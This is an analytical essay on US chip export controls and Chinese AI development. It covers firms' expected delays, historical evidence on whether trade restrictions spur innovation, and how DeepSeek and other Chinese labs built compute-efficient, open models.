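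Alibaba's outlook is less favourable. The company warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. The company also plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. The model's quality and timing will help show how much losing Nvidia's chips has set Alibaba back, and a good model would cast doubt on Sun's view that frontier training needs the most advanced processors.

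Cornelißen summarises what anonymous insiders told Reuters and The Information about two start-ups, Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It now aims for the end of the year, and the restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has been releasing a new flagship about every six months, and its Kimi K3 depended heavily on Nvidia chips abroad. If it loses all access to foreign computing power, the interval could grow to twelve months or more, in which case Kimi K4 would come out in mid-2027.

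Moonshot's twelve-month delay is a conditional forecast, and nobody has yet seen a delay that long, but it is plausible. If each flagship model needs a fixed amount of computing, and releases are limited by computing, a developer that loses half its compute will take twice as long between releases. A company that rents most of its best chips abroad could easily lose that much.

Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag even if each new model is no further behind the frontier at release. Suppose that Moonshot's models are five months behind when they come out. If it releases a model every six months, its lag rises to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every twelve months, its lag rises to 17 months and averages 11, three months more than with the shorter interval.

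Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence, because a model due in November must have been nearly finished when the rule came out in the middle of the month, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. The delay to the end of the year may well have other causes, such as ordinary technical trouble or American developers' measures against distillation, which Cornelißen names as a second reason for the delays. A further delay into 2027 would be easier to attribute to the rule.

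A company that expects to disappoint investors may want to blame Washington, and one trying to reassure them may exaggerate what Chinese chips can do. Lau's statement is still fairly strong evidence, because he told investors unwelcome news that they will be able to check within months.

### The argument that controls buy time

Supporters of export controls on chips argue that compute is the input China finds hardest to replace, so restricting it keeps the United States ahead during the years that matter most. They don't usually claim that the controls can stop Chinese AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case for controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), just after DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the industry's usual fall in costs. He also argued that AI smarter than almost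 all people would require millions of chips, which China could get only if the controls failed.

Amodei has an interest in the matter because his company competes with Chinese developers, but some of the best evidence for his argument comes from people with the opposite interest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Lin's and Lau's remarks also support Amodei's argument.

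Defenders of the controls argue that a delay of some months can justify the large effort, because a lead is worth more when AI is improving quickly and when AI systems themselves speed up research. The leading country could use the time to protect its networks against attacks by the next generation of models, or to test its own models more carefully. The benefit depends on what governments and companies do with that time. Compute also matters after training, because a country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. A country whose best model is only slightly behind could therefore still have AI doing much less work.

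Critics point out that chips have kept reaching Chinese developers despite the controls. Until November, developers could rent chips they couldn't buy, and if the estimate from EconoTimes is right, about a third of the computing power inside China arrived in breach of the controls. This is a good reason not to call the policy a success, but it also means that the lag so far understates what tighter controls could do. Evasion has also become more expensive, as prices for restricted chips have risen inside China, which suggests that they are scarcer. The November rule is the first serious attempt to close the rental route, and how much Chinese developers relied on it should become clear over the next year.

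Stockpiles also hide the effect of losing access to chips. Chinese companies bought chips, memory and processor dies before each restriction took effect, so they could carry on almost as before for a year or two. Defenders of the controls reply that stockpiles run out and become outdated. If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps quadrupling each year, a stockpile that is enough for one year's frontier model will be only a quarter of what is needed the next. On this view, the controls of 2022 and 2023 were bound to look ineffective at first.

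The hardest objection to answer is that China is building its own chip industry, and once that industry can supply enough good chips, American chip controls will no longer delay anyone. ITIF and Nvidia's Huang have argued against shutting American chips out of China, and some economists think the controls backfire by speeding up the search for substitutes. Defenders reply that the controls on chipmaking machines slow this process, and that the output China has to match keeps growing. If the world's output of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an industry that starts at 5% of Nvidia's output would have to grow almost fourfold a year to reach half of Nvidia's output in five years. That would be very fast for a manufacturer short of the best machines and memory, although China's developers could do a lot with much less than half.

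Before Chinese chips are good enough to train a frontier model, they can also reduce the delay. Using them to answer users' questions frees better foreign chips for training, and Tencent's experience suggests that this is already happening. The approach works only while a company has foreign chips to reassign, so it will help companies that own large stocks of Nvidia hardware more than start-ups that used to rent it.

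## Whether restrictions make the targeted country innovate more

Export controls make chip research in China harder because they keep out the best foreign machines, but they also make it more profitable because they keep out Nvidia's best chips. Economists have studied several earlier restrictions, the oldest from Napoleon's time. Some found much more innovation in the targeted country, and others found less.

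### How scarcity directs research

The British economist John Hicks proposed induced innovation in 1932. Daron Acemoglu's model of directed technical change shows when scarcity leads to innovation. In the model, producers use two inputs, each of which needs its own machines. An inventor pays a fixed cost to design a machine for one input and then earns a profit on every machine sold. If that input becomes scarce, goods made from it become expensive, so producers will pay more for a machine that processes it. But they also have less of it to process, so they need fewer machines.

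The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two inputs when relative prices change. If *Z* is the quantity of an input and *N* is the level of technology for using it, then in the long run

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} \propto \left(\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

If input 1 becomes four times as plentiful relative to input 2 and *σ* is 1.5, the technology for input 1 doubles relative to the technology for input 2. This ratio halves if *σ* is 0.5, because researchers focus on getting more out of the scarce input.

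Both results could apply to AI chips. Chinese chips can imperfectly replace American ones, so a ban on American chips should move research towards better Chinese chips and better software for them. Researchers can't easily replace chips with something else, so a shortage of compute should also lead to methods that need less of it, and Chinese AI labs have indeed worked hard on efficiency.

A ban also enlarges the market for domestic suppliers. Suppose a new AI chip costs $1 billion to design and earns $2,000 per unit, so the designer has to sell 500,000 to recover the cost. If Chinese buyers prefer Nvidia and the designer expects to sell only 100,000, nobody will fund the project. A ban that raises expected sales to 600,000 makes it worthwhile, even though the chip is no better. Chipmakers also gain experience from production, which raises their yields. This is the infant-industry argument,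 which Alexander Hamilton made for American manufacturing and Friedrich List made for German industry.

### When total innovation rises

Acemoglu's formula predicts the direction of research but not the total amount. Suppose a country has 100 research teams, and a ban raises the number working on chips from ten to 30. The country does more research than before if the government and chipmakers pay for 20 new teams, but the same amount if those 20 teams used to work on batteries. A study that counts only chip patents would probably find a large increase in both cases.

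Restrictions are more likely to increase total innovation in the targeted country if it has trained people and money to spare. Firms that lose the restricted input must also keep enough revenue to pay for research, and researchers must still be able to get the tools and knowledge they need. The restriction has to be hard to get around, since a firm that can buy the same product from another country has little reason to develop its own. Firms also have to expect the restriction to last long enough for them to recover their costs. China meets some of these conditions for AI chips. It has many engineers and a government willing to pay, but the controls also cover chipmaking machines and design software, which its chipmakers need for their research.

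### Two wars and the cotton trade

In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this blockade to test whether protection from British competition helped French cotton spinners. It compares parts of France that the blockade protected to different degrees, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the blockade's effects with everything else the wars changed. The blockade worked fairly well in northern Europe, so smugglers increasingly brought British goods in from the south, through places such as Gibraltar and Malta. Shipping goods from London to northern France became much more expensive, while the cost of shipping them to the south changed far less.

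Juhász estimated how much the cheapest route from London to each French department had lengthened, and compared the number of mechanical spindles in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. The empire's total rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, and spinning grew most where the longer route had increased protection most. Wool and leather, which France and Britain traded less, did not follow this pattern. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887.

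The French case is particularly relevant to chips because Britain also had export controls, banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain 18,000, despite French subsidies and industrial spies. French spinning expanded quickly only once the blockade kept British yarn out, although the ban on machines was still in force. But the French were adopting British technology, and protection didn't lead them to use newer types of machine. The technology was also fairly easy to obtain, since a jenny originally cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage. Protection also made yarn expensive for weavers. In one northern department, it cost two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade.

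Half a century later, Britain lost its main source of raw cotton. The American South supplied 77% of it in 1860, and the Union navy blockaded Southern ports during the Civil War of 1861 to 1865. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had seeds that were hard to remove. To test whether inventors responded, Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, compared patents for the three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems with patents for 19 other kinds of machine for preparing and spinning fibres.

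The three groups made up about 4–6% of these patents before the war and more than 15% during it, and patents in the other groups didn't increase. In Hanlon's main estimate, the war roughly tripled patents for machines suited to Indian cotton, relative to the rest. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had produced no cotton gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon calculates that by 1866–68 mills wasted 19–30% less of their Indian cotton than in 1862.

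The price of Indian cotton is further evidence. It fell relative to American cotton at first, as supply shifted towards India, but then recovered to its pre-war level and stayed at or above it until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low. Acemoglu's model predicts a recovery like Indian cotton's if *σ* is above 2, because better machines make buyers want more of the plentiful input. By analogy, software and tools developed for Chinese chips could keep up demand for those chips even if the United States lifted its controls. Despite the inventions, the shortage cut the cotton industry's output by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours.

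### Cutting off goods: the 2007 China Rule

The best modern evidence that restrictions increase innovation comes from a June 2007 US rule on exports with possible military uses. Exporters of certain goods needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would have a military use in China. Many avoided the legal risk by not selling the goods there at all. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Commerce Department dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

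| Outcome | Change in affected firms, relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |

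Affected firms also patented more in other technologies, so they didn't simply move researchers to the controlled ones. Granted patents increased too, so copying of foreign inventions probably doesn't explain the result. Private firms accounted for most of the response. Some of the additional inventors may have come from other companies, in which case China as a whole gained less than these firms did.

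The percentages make the effect look larger than it is because most firms patented very little. The share of affected firms that applied for any patent in a given year rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also report that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more patents related to them, but that was an increase of 0.07 patents per supplier, or about one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers. The 361% figure could also exaggerate the effect because the data on who supplied whom start only in 2014. A company that developed a replacement after 2007 and then found customers would count as a supplier, while one that tried and failed might not.

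The increase in patents remains when the researchers match each affected firm with a similar one, but the increase in R&D spending is no longer statistically significant. Help from the Chinese government is also hard to rule out as a cause, because Washington kept controls on the products with the most military value, and Beijing had its own reasons to support the same technologies. The study's checks cover state ownership, market concentration and tariffs, but not subsidies. More research didn't make up for the lost imports, as sales at the affected firms fell by 3.4%.

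### Cutting off firms: the Entity List

A company on the Entity List loses access to products that its competitors can usually still buy. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched Chinese firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when the researchers gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

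The decline in patenting came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners patented at least as much as before, and by some measures more. The decline was smaller among firms with many earlier patents and in sectors where China was already close to American technology. The main cause therefore seems to be lost access to people and knowledge.

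Cao and colleagues also found effects on firms that weren't on the list. Other Chinese firms working in the same technologies as the listed ones patented slightly less, as did firms in fields that build on those technologies. Patenting rose modestly in upstream fields, which supply the ideas that the sanctioned fields build on. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Sanctioned firms and the firms downstream of them became less profitable and less innovative, while upstream firms became more productive and did more original research. This fits the theory, because upstream firms gain customers without losing supplies.

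*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary paper, reaches the opposite conclusion about the sanctioned firms themselves. Among companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges, it found that those on the Entity List increased both R&D spending and patents. So did companies that imported the same goods from the United States and companies in the same industries as the sanctioned firms' Chinese suppliers. The United States added only 46 of the companies to the list while their shares were trading, and publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than most.

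*Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026) uses company data for 2015 to 2022 and finds that listing didn't raise R&D spending or R&D intensity (usually R&D as a share of revenue). Firms under the strictest licensing rules received more government money, and those under looser rules built up stocks.

Rising R&D intensity would be weak evidence of more research anyway. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cut firms' revenue by 58%, their workforce by 33% and their assets by 36%, though it generally didn't put them out of business. If revenue falls by 58% and R&D spending stays the same, R&D intensity becomes 2.4 times as high without any additional research. The paper, by three economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, mentions several other studies that find more patents or higher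 R&D intensity after listing, so the World Bank's result is far from the consensus.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

After a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010, China itself tightened limits on rare-earth exports, and world prices rose 10- to 45-fold. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that depended heavily on rare earths with those that didn't. Outside China, the dependent industries filed many more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Within the year, carmakers such as Toyota and Honda announced work on products with less or no rare-earth content.

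These industries also increased their exports. In an industry whose sensitivity to rare earths was one standard deviation above average, annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher between 2010 and 2018 than in the years before. Similar industries in China, where rare earths were still plentiful, had no such gain. China relaxed its limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

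Alfaro and colleagues also built a model of world trade, in which such a policy backfires when users can't easily replace the input with labour but inventors can find ways to use much less of it. If technology is fixed, China gains a lot and other countries lose, but those countries avoid nearly all of the loss once companies can innovate. The model also implies that research in one area makes further research there harder, perhaps because the number of researchers is fixed. Some of the response may therefore have come at the expense of other inventions.

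### Why the results conflict

The clearest difference is between restrictions that deny a product to a whole country and those that deny it to particular firms. If a whole country loses a product, a company that develops a replacement can sell it to every former user. If only one firm loses it, the replacement may have only one buyer, and that firm also loses business to rivals who can still buy the original. This probably explains much of the difference between the China Rule study's findings and the World Bank's. It also fits the gains among upstream suppliers, since a customer as large as Huawei can support many of them by itself.

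Being behind the technological frontier both helps and hurts a country trying to replace restricted goods. British machine makers in the 1860s, and Japanese and European manufacturers in 2010, were among the best in the world and could invent ways to cope with a shortage. A country further behind can copy existing products, which is easier than inventing new ones, but it depends more on foreign tools and advice. Many Chinese importers were probably in this position in 2007. Catching up is hardest when the product keeps improving quickly, as AI chips do.

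The studies also cover different periods. The China Rule data cover the six years after the rule, when Chinese companies were rapidly increasing their research anyway. Most firms in the Entity List studies joined the list in 2018 or later, so researchers could observe only a few years, some of them during the pandemic. In Britain, patents for machines suited to Indian cotton peaked in the third year of the war, and developing an advanced chip or chipmaking machine takes much longer than redesigning a cotton gin. The newer studies may therefore have measured the disruption but ended too early to capture much of the response.

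Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Chinese authorities long paid companies to file them, which encouraged applications of little value. Han and colleagues found that Chinese firms in sectors more separated from American technology filed more patents but were less productive and profitable, which they describe as reinventing the wheel. Patent counts could also understate innovation, because a sanctioned company has good reasons to keep its inventions secret and little reason to file patents in foreign markets it can no longer serve.

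Subsidies make every result from China harder to interpret. If Beijing gives more money to firms that Washington restricts, the studies measure the combined effect of the restrictions and the subsidies. That combined effect may be what matters to an American official, because Beijing would probably respond the same way again. But it is weaker evidence of whether scarcity itself leads firms to innovate, and the subsidy money might otherwise have funded other research.

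| Study | How the case resembles AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Juhász | Domestic producers gained customers while a foreign ban limited access to the best machines | The machines were cheap and easier to copy |
| Hanlon | Users had to make a worse substitute work | British inventors kept their tools and knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | The United States restricted products for all of China, including electronics | Most users were ordinary manufacturers |
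| Cao and colleagues | Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the Entity List | Competitors could often keep buying |
| Alfaro and colleagues | Users had few alternatives and one dominant supplier | Researchers didn't need large amounts of rare earths to experiment |

The China Rule is the closest modern case to the ban on AI chips, because it covered products and applied to a whole country. For Chinese chipmakers, French cotton spinning is a better comparison, because the spinners gained a protected market but had limited access to foreign machines. The controls will therefore probably lead Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers to do more research. It is less certain how much their chips will improve, because a modern lithography machine is much harder to copy than a spinning jenny. AI developers are in a worse position than the users of rare earths or cotton, because they need chips to experiment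 with ways of using fewer chips.

### The argument that the controls have backfired

Executives at companies that sell chips or chip designs are among the best-known people who say that the controls help China. René Haas, the head of Arm, which earns licence fees from Chinese chip designers, has warned that restrictions force rival technologies to develop elsewhere. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure while running Nvidia, which was losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales because of them.

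People without such an interest also argue that restrictions spur innovation in the targeted country. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, has concluded that American restrictions have on balance accelerated China's drive to innovate. Jaya Wen, one of the economists behind the China Rule study, warns in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) that the strategy may backfire. Before the dispute over chips, a 1996 report from the US National Academies predicted that controls on encryption software could stimulate foreign competition. However, Gina Raimondo, defending the 2022 controls she was responsible for as commerce secretary, said in 2024 that they were working and that Chinese technology was still years behind.

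More research in China doesn't by itself show that the controls backfired. The controls backfire only if they lead China to get good chips sooner than it otherwise would have, or bring it some other gain that outweighs the delay to its AI. None of these studies measures either. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or made firms substantially more productive.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. A national technology plan of 2006 already included large projects on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In June 2014 the government published a strategy for catching up with the world's best chipmakers by 2030, and that September it set up an investment fund that began with about 139 billion yuan. Patent citations also fit this account. Han and colleagues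 find that they show China's dependence on American technology peaking around 2009 and then declining, years before the main controls.

The controls didn't start China's chip drive, but they could still have sped it up. The third round of the investment fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two together. More importantly, government money had not solved the problem of finding customers. Han and colleagues also studied an earlier Chinese programme to support strategic industries. Firms in the sectors it favoured became more closely tied to American technology, and the quality of their innovation didn't measurably improve. Companies apparently preferred to build on foreign products when they could, and the controls took away that choice, which subsidies had not done.

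However, Beijing can also close the Chinese market to American chips. In 2025 it told large technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, so selling more American chips wouldn't necessarily keep the market open. This weakens the case for relaxing the controls as a way to slow Huawei, but doesn't refute it, because Chinese officials would find it harder to keep better chips from their own AI developers if those chips were freely available.

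The argument also applies more to chips than to the machines that make them. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, whom they would find harder to serve under a ban on machines. Someone mainly worried about China's chip industry could therefore consistently favour strict controls on machines and looser ones on chips. Controls on machines also encourage innovation by giving Chinese toolmakers a market, unless other countries fill the gap. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that after the United States unilaterally restricted sales to China, the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Chinese purchases from other countries reduce the pressure on China to develop its own machines, but they also help its chipmakers expand.

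Huawei's growing sales inside China aren't enough to show whether restrictions spur innovation, because its customers have few alternatives. After the Napoleonic Wars, French exports of cotton goods increased substantially, which suggested that at least some spinners could now compete with the British. Similar evidence for China would be Huawei winning large orders for AI chips in countries where buyers could just as easily choose Nvidia.

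## How Chinese developers turned to efficient and open models

Several Chinese developers responded to the chip shortage by designing models that need less from each chip, rather than accepting a delay, and they published the results. Export controls may therefore have changed what these developers built as well as how fast they built it. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Newer models have overtaken it, but the leading Chinese models of 2026 still build on its design.

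### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the 2022 controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company used these chips more efficiently.

V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In most of the model's layers, a router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. If *u* is the layer's input for a token, the output is

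$$h = u + E_0(u) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 8}} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is an expert that every token uses, the *E<sub>i</sub>* are the eight chosen experts, and the weights *g<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, put the training cost at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them every time, and needs 2,448 billion operations.

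This works only if the load is spread fairly evenly across the experts, because the other chips have to wait for a chip that holds a heavily used expert. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

V3 also saves memory. A language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, and it keeps a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V3 compresses these results into a short list of numbers, using a method called multi-head latent attention. Its cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache fills about 7 of a chip's 80 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same chips can serve more users at once.

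DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so the engineers kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. They also scaled the numbers in small groups, so one extreme value would distort only its own group. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

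The slower links of the H800 were a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, which has to send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. In V3's training, moving data took about as long as calculating, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that moves the data for one batch of text while the chips calculate on another. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers, where faster internal links carried it to the right chips.

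Only some of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques were a response to export controls. US rules had led Nvidia to cut the speed of the links inside a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second on chips for China, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each calculation and constantly exchange results. The limit of four servers per token would make sense on an unrestricted H100 too, because the speed gap between links inside a server and links between servers is even wider there. Smaller caches and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip.

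### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of that cost was for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took less than two months.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the official training of V3 and, according to the technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. It is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training isn't included either. The omitted costs could be much larger than the figure itself, since experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Comparing the figure with an American company's whole research budget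 is therefore misleading.

Pre-training V3 still took only about 3.7×10²⁴ operations, at 250 billion per token, which is less than a fifth of what GPT-4 probably needed two years earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The saving is compatible with Amodei's view that V3 was roughly in line with the industry's falling costs, because an ordinary rate of improvement adds up to a large saving over two years.

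### The models of 2026

Chinese developers have since made their models much larger while using a smaller share of the parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
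| Kimi K3, from Moonshot (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 saves the most computation and memory on long texts, which matter for AI agents that work through many documents or long stretches of code. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. It stores most of its experts as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but doesn't yet make calculations faster, because current chips process 4-bit numbers at the same speed as 8-bit ones. A smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek said in July that the official release of V4-Flash scored far higher as an agent than the preview of V4-Pro, as Liu (2026) reports in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*.

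V4 also shows the limits of this approach. V4-Pro uses 1.3 times as many parameters per token as V3 and was trained on 2.2 times as many tokens, so its pre-training took roughly three times as much compute. Frontier training compute, at its usual growth rate, would have increased at least sixfold between the two models. DeepSeek was getting more efficient, but it was probably scaling up more slowly than its American rivals.

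Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model released in February, says the company optimised the model from the first day for seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. Huawei had done similar work as a chipmaker. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how well DeepSeek's models suit Huawei's hardware. An American developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to spend engineers' time on seven Chinese alternatives, so Z.ai's work is better evidence of redirected effort than a smaller cache is.

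Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On its product site, Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 but still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 activates only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but it uses almost three times as many parameters per token as V3, so Chinese developers haven't given up on scale. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes a wider push towards very large models, with developers also competing on price.

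It is unclear how scarce chips were for Moonshot when it trained K3. The company hasn't disclosed which chips it used, how many, or for how long, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The site guesses that Moonshot had several thousand H100-generation chips and no large cluster of newer ones. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused the company of distilling Fable. Nvidia's head disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

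In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, as Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far too few to train K3. Moonshot wanted many more, but it dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the new rule on rented compute, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Kratsios is right, scarcity only partly explains K3, because Moonshot also used chips that the controls were meant to keep from China.

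### What a study of China's open models found

Jin and colleagues argue that restrictions made open models more valuable in China, because developers can run and adapt them without depending on a foreign company. To test this, they counted forks on the code-hosting site GitHub. A fork is a copy of a software project that a developer makes to use or change it. They looked at the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

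Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among users associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among users associated with the United States. The Chinese increase was strongest around the rules that directly restricted computing power.

The study's main weakness is how it assigns forks to countries. It counts every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as is usual for GitHub data, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The "Chinese" series probably contains most Chinese activity, but it also contains a lot of activity from elsewhere.

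The timing of the events also makes the results harder to interpret. The study measures changes from the week before each event, and for the rules of 7 October 2022, that week was China's National Day holiday, when many developers weren't working. DeepSeek released V3 less than five weeks after the rules of December 2024, and a popular new model would increase forking even without export controls. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other software, which should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of a new model. Some of the forks were of American projects, since Chinese developers also used American open models extensively. The results are consistent with restrictions increasing Chinese interest in open models, but they can't establish that this happened.

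The evidence on research direction has a similar problem. Since the third quarter of 2022, China has gained on the United States in the number of papers on topics such as model compression, more efficient fine-tuning and running AI on phones. But the study compares numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's output doubles and America's grows by half, while the share on efficiency stays the same, China will have 200 such papers and the United States 150. The study's measure would rise by 50 even though neither country had changed its emphasis. Chinese AI research as a whole did grow quickly. The data also begin in 2022, too late to show whether the trend was under way before the controls.

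American patents mention models such as Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies do write about the Chinese models in their papers, so Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance staff keep the models out of patents. That is plausible, but delay may also be part of the explanation, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing and few American companies paid much attention to DeepSeek before 2025. Either way, patents probably understate how much American companies use Chinese models.

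### Other reasons for efficiency and openness

Efficiency research began long before the controls and continued everywhere. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain about a year after K2, roughly matching the field's annual pace of 2.8-fold from 2012 to 2023. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but they provide no evidence that scarcity made Moonshot unusually inventive. DeepSeek's technical report also credits earlier work by others on mixtures of experts, low-precision training and predicting several tokens at once.

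American developers also have strong reasons to save compute. Cutting compute costs by 10% saves $1 billion for a company that spends $10 billion, but only $10 million for one that spends $100 million. Nvidia, which is unlikely to be short of its own chips, has released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open mixture-of-experts model designed for efficiency. The American start-up Zyphra cites Nemotron 3 Nano in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). The leading closed developers publish little about their methods, so outsiders see far more of China's efficiency research than of theirs, and Chinese developers may seem more distinctive than they are.

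Openness has other causes. Before the controls on AI chips, China's 2015 Internet Plus strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and its 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities. Openness also serves China's diplomacy. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents Chinese open models as a benefit to poorer countries and contrasts them with a Western "closed" path.

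A developer behind the frontier finds it hard to charge high prices for a closed model, but it may win users by giving one away. *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* (Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese business model that combines open models with large-scale commercial deployment. The French company Mistral also released open mixture-of-experts models, although it faced no chip ban, so being behind the frontier may explain openness better than chip restrictions do.

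The shortage of chips could still have strengthened these motives. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because it couldn't meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). After it published the parameters a week later, companies with their own chips could serve the model to customers Moonshot had to turn away. Publishing the parameters helps a model spread, though it earns the developer less than serving those customers itself would.

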